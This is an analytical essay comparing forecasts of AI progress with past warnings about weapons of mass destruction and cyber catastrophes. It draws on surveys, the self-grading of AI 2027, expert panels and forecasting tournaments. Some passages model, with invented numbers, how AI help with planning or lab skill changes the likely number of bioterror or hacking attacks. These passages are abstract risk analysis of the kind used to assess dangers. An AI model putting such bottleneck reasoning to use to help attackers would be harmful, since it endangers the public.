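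The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how much expectations about the speed of AI progress can affect estimates of risk. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 5% if it progresses rapidly. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who thought rapid progress was 20% likely should put the risk at 1.8%, and someone who thought it was 80% likely should put it at 4.2%. Their estimates would differ by more than a factor of two even if they agreed about how dangerous each kind of AI would be.

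### The AI Digest survey

Forecasts for a single year are the easiest to check. In a survey by AI Digest, 421 volunteers predicted how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Most had heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or on X. According to Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the forecasters expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. One might expect such a group to overestimate progress.

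| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
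| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk level to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy risk level to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

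The starting scores in parentheses include OpenAI's o3 model, which some forecasters knew about when they answered and others did not.

On RE-Bench, people whose forecasts were nearly right tended to rely on past rates of improvement, while many who guessed too low gave hardly any reasons. The FrontierMath forecast was excellent partly by luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterward, so the errors partly canceled when Epoch AI combined the two groups.

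Forecasters made their largest benchmark error on Cybench, which tests hacking, the subject closest to a dangerous capability. Their forecasts were too low because some thought the test looked hard and did not extend the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high because many expected scores to climb quickly to the test's practical ceiling of about 90%.

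Some people also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% that perfect calibration would produce. However, the hundred or so ranges for each benchmark all concern the same result, so this is closer to five tests of calibration than to several hundred. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

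The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. Even starting from $6.4 billion, a forecaster who assumed that growth would continue at the 2024 rate would have predicted about $20 billion, which is a third too low.

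Todd's explanation is that OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. When two quantities grow at different steady rates, their total speeds up as the faster one becomes a larger share of it. OpenAI began 2025 at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, so extending each company's growth separately gives

$$5.5 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 10 \approx 28$$

billion dollars, which is close to the result. (Todd knew the 2025 figures when he wrote, so a forecaster a year earlier would have been less sure of the two rates.)

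The forecasters did worse on OpenAI's risk levels. Their Brier score on the three questions that resolved was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its system.) Many doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon, so they put the chance of a rise to "high" at only 30%.

Epoch AI's view that these doubts turned out to be wrong is too strong, because the question resolved on what OpenAI declared, and the company first applied the "high" level as a precaution. The forecasters misjudged OpenAI's decision, but they may have been less wrong about the capability, given how little AI helped the novices in that summer's laboratory trial.

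Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, decided how the survey's questions resolved. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he notes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for that date. But people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks just as well as people who expected it sooner. Some people expect high scores but still expect human-level AI to come late, because they think high scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore can't show which group is right about 2030.

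### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded themselves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a detailed story in which, during 2027, AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The authors included numerical predictions so they could check them later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had one company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group thought the real lead was two months at most. Most of its descriptive predictions held up, including that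 AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined their results. The average of all the individual predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors chose to average across categories because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less central. This choice was reasonable, and it made their own scenario look less accurate.

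A mistake in one of their graphs matters more. The graph showed how METR's 80% time horizon for programming would grow if events followed the scenario, but the published line rose faster than their model implied. The real horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published line and 1.04 times the pace of the corrected one. A reader who trusted the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, when on this measure it was almost exactly on time.

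The authors calculated that at 65% of the original pace, the rise to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computing power and staff slowed. They soon changed their minds again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because growth in METR's data was faster, and partly because Kokotajlo had cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one after a new model impressed him. The second change is a judgment about what full automation requires, which is hard to confirm with a benchmark.

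### The expert panel and the Riemann hypothesis

The AI Digest forecasters were mostly young enthusiasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a more established group of 339 experts, known as LEAP, which includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them regularly, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

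In August and September 2025, the institute asked experts when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems since 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

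LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes their reasons. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Pessimists argued that the problems needed new concepts and that AI could only apply known techniques. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

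On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Two organizations behind the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

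The proof came 14 months after the survey, but the forecasting question has not resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, which can happen no sooner than two years after publication. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Mayland put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of the two-year rule.

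The forecast for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and the median expert will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 despite not foreseeing a proof that already exists. The forecast for 2030 is a better test. Under the two-year rule, a "yes" by the end of 2030 requires a published proof by the end of 2028. If the chance was the same every month, the median expert's 20% implies only about an 8% chance of a proof within 14 months. This figure is rough because many experts probably overlooked the rule, but the proof clearly came sooner than most of them expected.

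Hassabis's forecast was more accurate than that of the Clay Institute's president. The Riemann proof came about four months after the period Hassabis had given, though it used another company's model and solved a different problem from the one he was thought to mean. His interest in promoting his company was a good reason to check the claim, but forecasters who dismissed it on those grounds did worse than those who took it seriously.

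The panel has also underestimated AI on other tests, as forecasters did in a 2022 tournament. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

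A second example rests on a larger set of problems. In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert surveyed expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

### Dates for general AI

The same survey asked about a much broader milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

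Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40%, and the year by which they give it a 50% chance is probably in the late 2050s. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore overstate their confidence.

Company leaders expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. Murphy and colleagues summarize the leaders' public predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Nobody can score either set of dates yet. The leaders also use different definitions, so one could reasonably claim success while another was still waiting. If no company has such a system by the end of 2029, the leaders will have been wrong. AGI arriving in 2035 would still be consistent with the panel's forecast, because the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if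 it comes this century.

Even careful surveys can misreport how likely experts think an early date is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would choose each scenario of AI progress in 2030. The average answer for "rapid" progress, the scenario closest to what some company leaders predict, was 23%, and the institute's 2025 report presented this as the chance the average expert gave to that scenario. But an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

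### A faster pace at Anthropic

A forecast that extends a trend is reliable only if the trend continues. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. Starting from five-hour tasks, AI would reach tasks of about 16 hours in a year at the slower rate and 40 hours at the faster one.

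Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this change led her to underestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 that the horizon at a 50% success rate would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. She had already raised her estimate above the long-run trend, which implied less than 20 hours. Within two months a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. That measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model.

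Some people have also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) said he had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 fairly persuasive, and these implied that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August. It didn't, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

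That forecast now looks too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The staff guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration.

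METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

A lasting change in the pace of AI progress would shift every forecast date based on the older trend. A capability expected in six years at the old rate would take 4.6 years at 1.3 times that rate, three years at twice the rate, and two years at three times the rate. This calculation applies best to skills that improve with benchmark scores, such as finding flaws in software. Faster AI research does not by itself speed up laboratory work or make a hostile government more willing to attack.

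Some forecasters think the pace will keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress depends on computing power and better methods, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must multiply researchers' work by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. If gains that large feed into still better AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

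Her figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but neither number is reliable. Hers comes from a very simple model, and theirs depends on their own sense of how much AI helps them, and people are poor judges of this. In METR's randomized trial of early-2025 programming tools, developers took longer with AI than without it. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but METR's newer evidence is harder to interpret than a trial.

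Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of their original scenario, *AI 2027*. The report surprised them. Less than three months earlier, under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%. In early 2026 they had estimated that the world was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, so anyone who pushed back their dates in response had to bring them forward again within the year.

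All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will become good enough at research that a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts have probabilities and a deadline only a year away, but they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments slow it substantially, a late arrival won't show that the forecasters were wrong.

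## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Forecasters in the AI surveys often predicted less than what happened, while the WMD Commission and many of the people who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor predicted more. The table below lists one claim from each of the seven cases. A forecast ran early if the event came after the forecast date or still hasn't come, and late if the event came before that date.

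| Case | Claim | Made in | Type | Outcome by December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism after 2001 | An attack with a weapon of mass destruction is more likely than not by the end of 2013 | 2008 | Harm | No such attack | Too early |
| Amateur biology | People outside professional laboratories will soon be able to make dangerous viruses | 2003 onward | Capability | Professionals could, but no known amateur had come close by 2014 | Too early |
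| Gain-of-function research | The riskiest flu work has a 0.01–0.12% chance of causing a pandemic per laboratory-year | 2014 | Harm | No pandemic traced to such work | Cannot be scored |
| AI and biological weapons | There is a "substantial risk" that AI will supply "all the missing pieces" by 2025–26 | 2023 | Capability | AI had much of the knowledge, but novices rarely finished the work | On time for knowledge, probably too early for the rest |
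| Cyber Pearl Harbor | A devastating attack will hit the power grid or information networks within ten years | 2004 | Harm | No such attack | Too early |
| AI hacking | Fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | 2025 | Capability | Simpler automated attacks have happened | Not settled, may prove too late |
| AI progress | Scores on five AI tests at the end of 2025 | Around January 2025 | Capability | Two scores well above the forecast, two close to it, one below | Slightly too late |

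The table suggests that forecasts of harm tend to predict dates that are too early, while forecasts of AI test scores tend to predict dates that are too late. It doesn't suggest that capability forecasts in general predict dates that are too late, because the claims about amateur biology were too early.

### Testing the pattern

A 2022 tournament offers a separate check, because the same 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about several technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that subject experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred on four AI tests, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to one of these results, the gold-medal score that AI achieved at the International Mathematical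 Olympiad in July 2025.

The same forecasters overestimated green technology. The median expert predicted that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters underestimated software but overestimated equipment that somebody has to build, pay for and run.

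Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 came out similarly. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was far ahead of her predictions in mathematics, but she knew of no clear case of AI organizing a child's birthday party from start to finish, and it was far from being able to organize a wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

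Both halves of the pattern have exceptions. AI did worse than forecasters expected on SWE-bench Verified and in the laboratory trial with novices, and it fell behind the pace of *AI 2027*. On the harm side, US intelligence analysts were right in 2013 to give a crippling cyberattack within two years only a "remote chance". Two years later, their director's assessment left out ransomware, which later shut down a major pipeline.

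Some real-world effects arrive sooner than people expect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest forecasters as probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone, yet they still expected too little revenue. But revenue differs from an attack, because millions of people wanted to buy the product and nobody was trying to stop them.

Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rule. Only two of the harm forecasts in the table have a clear result, and the three AI cases all depend on the same rapid improvement in the same few companies' models. Part of the pattern also comes from how people find cases. A warning is a claim that something *will* happen, so a wrong one is nearly always too early. Someone who wrongly thought an attack was unlikely probably said nothing memorable. In a survey about test scores, by contrast, everyone gives a number, which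 can be too high or too low.

### From capability to harm

There is still good reason to expect harm to lag behind capability. An attacker needs skill, materials, a motive, an opportunity and a way past the target's defenses, and a test score measures only part of the skill.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying four quantities:

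$$\text{yearly damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}$$

Murray and colleagues then estimated how each quantity would change as AI scored better on two hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time raised the expected damage, and no single quantity accounted for most of the rise. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the models. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, the quantity closest to what a benchmark measures. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

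Multiplying across the steps as if they were unrelated can give a misleading result. The few people who can do the hardest step can usually do the easier ones already, so making an easy step easier hardly increases the number of people who can do them all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to start an epidemic. Fifty of them could plan the work, ten could do the laboratory work, and nine could do both. Each of those nine has a 0.1% chance per year of getting the materials, making an attempt and getting past every defense. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.009 a year, or about one every 111 years.

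Then an AI model starts giving excellent planning advice, and the number of people who can plan an attack rises tenfold, to 500. Only ten people can do the laboratory work, as before, so at most ten can do both. The expected number of attacks rises to 0.010 a year, or one every 100 years. The danger would barely change, even though a benchmark of planning skill would show a huge advance.

Some years later, a new machine makes the laboratory work easier, so 100 people can do it instead of ten. If all 100 are among those who can now plan an attack, the expected number of attacks rises to 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Both improvements were tenfold, but only the second made attacks ten times as frequent, because laboratory skill was limiting how many people could carry one out.

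Something like the first improvement happened in Hong and colleagues' trial, where AI helped with some steps but few people in either group could join the pieces of DNA.

AISI's 32-step hacking test shows how suddenly the total can change when a limit goes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects the results. GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, though with a smaller computing budget than later models had. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16, but none of the three ever took over the whole network. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 averaged 22 steps and finished in two of ten attempts. Anyone counting only completed takeovers would have seen no progress across a year and a half of new models. (Two successes in ten are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.)

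The number of steps also affects who is most likely to attack. *Who Should We Fear More* presents a mathematical model in which a biological attack that takes many steps probably comes from a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. For example, suppose a government has a 90% chance of completing each step and each of 1,000 amateurs has a 10% chance. With five steps, the government succeeds 59% of the time, and the expected number of successful amateurs is 0.01. With two steps, the government succeeds 81% of the time, and the expected number of successful amateurs is ten.

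People also start with different capabilities. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs and AI adds others. The same model could complete the ladder for a trained biologist but leave a novice several rungs short.

People who have everything they need to use a dangerous capability may still choose not to. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* suggests that "low tech" methods may be especially attractive to bioterrorists, so advanced methods could become easier without many bioterrorists switching to them. Choices like this are also hard to forecast. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 69 of the annual report's own forecasts and scores them 57% overall, counting partly correct ones as half. The forecasts were more accurate about how technology would develop and what its builders would do than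 about what dealmakers and governments would do within a year.

### Biology, hacking and AI compared

Forecasts about hacking go out of date sooner than forecasts about biology, because attackers and forecasters can both learn faster in computing. A program that tries a password gets an answer in seconds, and a developer can test a new AI model soon after training it. In biology, cells take days to grow, and the trial with novices needed eight weeks for one comparison.

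AI progress has the most measurements, but they are less reliable than they look. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. It found that different versions of a test did not always use the same scale, testing methods changed, and many of the repeated results came from a few sources. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The best models now score about 93% on Cybench, so it can show little further progress in hacking.

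Measuring progress is hardest in biology. Experts who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain data, differences between environments and tacit knowledge make it difficult to measure how much AI helps. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can easily tell whether that has changed since the last warning.

Hacking ability also spreads more freely, because anyone can copy software. A dangerous DNA sequence is easy to copy too, but laboratory skill is not. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, treats the move from planning to physical work as a dividing line on the way to biological harm. Most hacking has no such line, because an AI agent can plan and carry out an attack on the same computer.

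A company can slow the spread by limiting who uses its model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that a company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would allow in order to keep the expected extra damage under $1 billion a year. The figure is only illustrative because many of the inputs are guesses.

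### Forecasters with something to gain

Many of the people who gave these warnings stood to gain from being believed, and their records are mixed. Demis Hassabis was nearly right about mathematics and Dario Amodei about knowledge of virology, but the predictions that biology would soon be easy for everyone were far too early.

Skeptics with a stake in the outcome have a mixed record too. Ron Fouchier, who made his living from the kind of experiment he was defending, gave one of the least believable estimates in these cases. Brito and Watkins, whose employer generally opposed regulation, were right that the evidence for a cyber catastrophe was thin but too quick to dismiss the idea that foreign hackers were preparing inside American infrastructure. A newer dispute is still open. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*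 against reports that AI will soon match superforecasters.

No study appears to have tested whether people with a stake forecast dangerous capabilities worse than others do. The closest evidence from AI concerns general progress. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Compared with other forecasters, they did worst on tests where they had predicted too much progress, which is the error their reputations would suggest. They chose to share their names, so colleagues who did worse may have stayed anonymous.

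Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of AI industry professionals and those of academics or policy specialists, even though company heads expect much faster progress. This suggests that working in the industry doesn't shift forecasts much, but it isn't evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

Finance has better data, but the results conflict. *Conflict of Interest or Information Sharing* found that analysts affiliated with the Korean business groups they covered were less accurate and more optimistic than independent ones. Agrawal and Chen (2012) studied American analysts whose employers also did investment banking or brokerage. According to CXO Advisory, an early draft of that study covered 3,000 analysts at 163 firms and found no systematic link between these conflicts of interest and the accuracy or bias of quarterly earnings forecasts.

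Anyone can soon check an analyst's forecast against the company's published accounts. But hardly anyone checks whether warnings about dangerous capabilities come true, so people who exaggerate them and skeptics who dismiss them risk less than analysts do.

### When past false alarms stop being informative

Each decade without a catastrophe makes the next warning sound less believable, but how much we should discount it depends on whether the hardest step has become easier.

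In the invented example, the chance of 20 years without an attack was about 84% at the original rate. Anyone who had warned of an attack in each of those years would have raised 20 false alarms. But once the new machine makes laboratory work easy, the chance of another 20 years without an attack is only about 14%. The first 20 years are evidence only about the risk when ten people could do the work, and now 100 can.

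Only the years since the change are evidence about the new risk, and there may be very few of them. Two years without an attack have a probability of about 98% if the laboratory step is still hard and 82% if it has become easy, so they favor the view that it is still hard by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. An observer who thinks the two views equally likely should expect 0.055 attacks a year, more than five times the rate before the machine.

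The old record still has some value, especially as evidence about motive. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* records that life scientists at Swiss workshops considered misuse very unlikely, partly because many of the tools had existed for years and the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse of research. This suggests that very few trained biologists want to kill people, and a better AI model doesn't change that. The record is weaker evidence about non-biologists, whose intentions mattered less while they lacked the skill.

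People who raised false alarms in the past often said that the limiting step had changed, which is also a reason to demand evidence when someone says so now. For hacking, that evidence exists. AI models can take over small, weakly defended networks on their own, and attackers have used AI agents to break into real networks. The years before 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how often automated attacks will happen. For biology, the best evidence is still a trial of AI models that are now more than a year old.

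## Which forecasting methods have been accurate

The date in a warning can come from one expert's judgment, the average of many people's forecasts, a trend line, a market price or an AI model. Researchers have scored the accuracy of all these methods, mostly on fairly common events whose outcomes are known within a few years. Warnings about dangerous capabilities usually concern rarer events and longer periods, so a good score is only a partial reason to trust the method behind a warning.

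### Political experts and superforecasters

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the first large study, collecting about 29,000 predictions on politics and economics from 284 experts over almost 20 years (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). He usually offered three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and experts rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those who most disliked uncertainty were especially likely to exaggerate how well they had done on longer-range forecasts in their own fields.

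Tetlock rejects the popular claim that the study proves experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, explains that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and struggled to beat base rates when predicting changes of leader, policy or economic conditions. Most questions looked one to five years ahead, so the study couldn't show whether longer forecasts are futile. Tetlock had also promised the experts anonymity, which gave them little reason to do their best.

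The US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, held a forecasting competition from 2011 to 2013. Five research teams forecast more than 200 events, from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan, and IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method beat the simple average of forecasts by untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%.

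Tetlock and colleagues attribute about 10% of the improvement to recruiting better forecasters, 10% to training in probability and 10% to putting people in teams or prediction markets. The largest gain, 35%, came from the algorithm that combined the forecasts, which pushed their average away from 50%. For example, if the average forecast is 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and squaring them would give 49 to 9, or 84%. This adjustment is reasonable when each forecaster knows something the others don't, because nobody's own estimate then reflects all the evidence, but it would be a mistake with experts who have all read the same briefing.

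Each year the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the project's second year they beat the accuracy goals that IARPA had set for the fourth, although skeptics had expected their luck to run out. They scored higher than other forecasters on intelligence and political knowledge, were more open-minded and spent more time revising their forecasts, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They also had talented teammates and a flattering label, and by 2014 the project had not worked out how much these had improved their accuracy.

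Superforecasters' advantage over experts is less certain than their reputation suggests. They are often said to have beaten intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* traces this claim to a comparison between the forecasting project's best algorithm and the analysts' prediction market. The algorithm won partly because it combined forecasts better. The same review found surprisingly few studies comparing experts with generalists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

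### Nuclear forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also asked some longer-range questions. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and to back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The questions that looked up to 25 years ahead had resolved by 2022, though a few about nuclear war run until 2097. Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

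The results from Tetlock and his colleagues are some of the best evidence that experts can foresee a dangerous capability decades ahead. A bomb program takes years and needs large facilities, which may give specialists more evidence to work from than they have for a sudden secession. But the samples were small, the forecasters were in a hurry, and the researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give them a chance. People counted as experts if they had postgraduate training in a relevant subject and saw the topic as central to their work.

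The ranking also depends partly on luck. The experts' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war before then.

The study also considers an error that anyone can look for on the day a forecast comes out. If the chance of a nuclear war is 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Someone who adds up the years gets 100%, and someone who averages them gets 1%. In Senator Lugar's 2005 survey, the median chance of a major chemical attack was 15% within five years and also 15% within ten. Read literally, this leaves no risk at all in the second five years. (The two medians could come from different people, so no individual need have made this mistake.)

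### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate, nuclear war and biology. They first forecast alone, then joined teams where they debated their answers and could revise them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

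Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

The typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

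The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change will look accurate on such questions, but it would have failed badly on AI. The table shows the chance each group gave to four results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
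| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on each of the four results, by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single case than to four separate ones. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, would therefore overstate the evidence.

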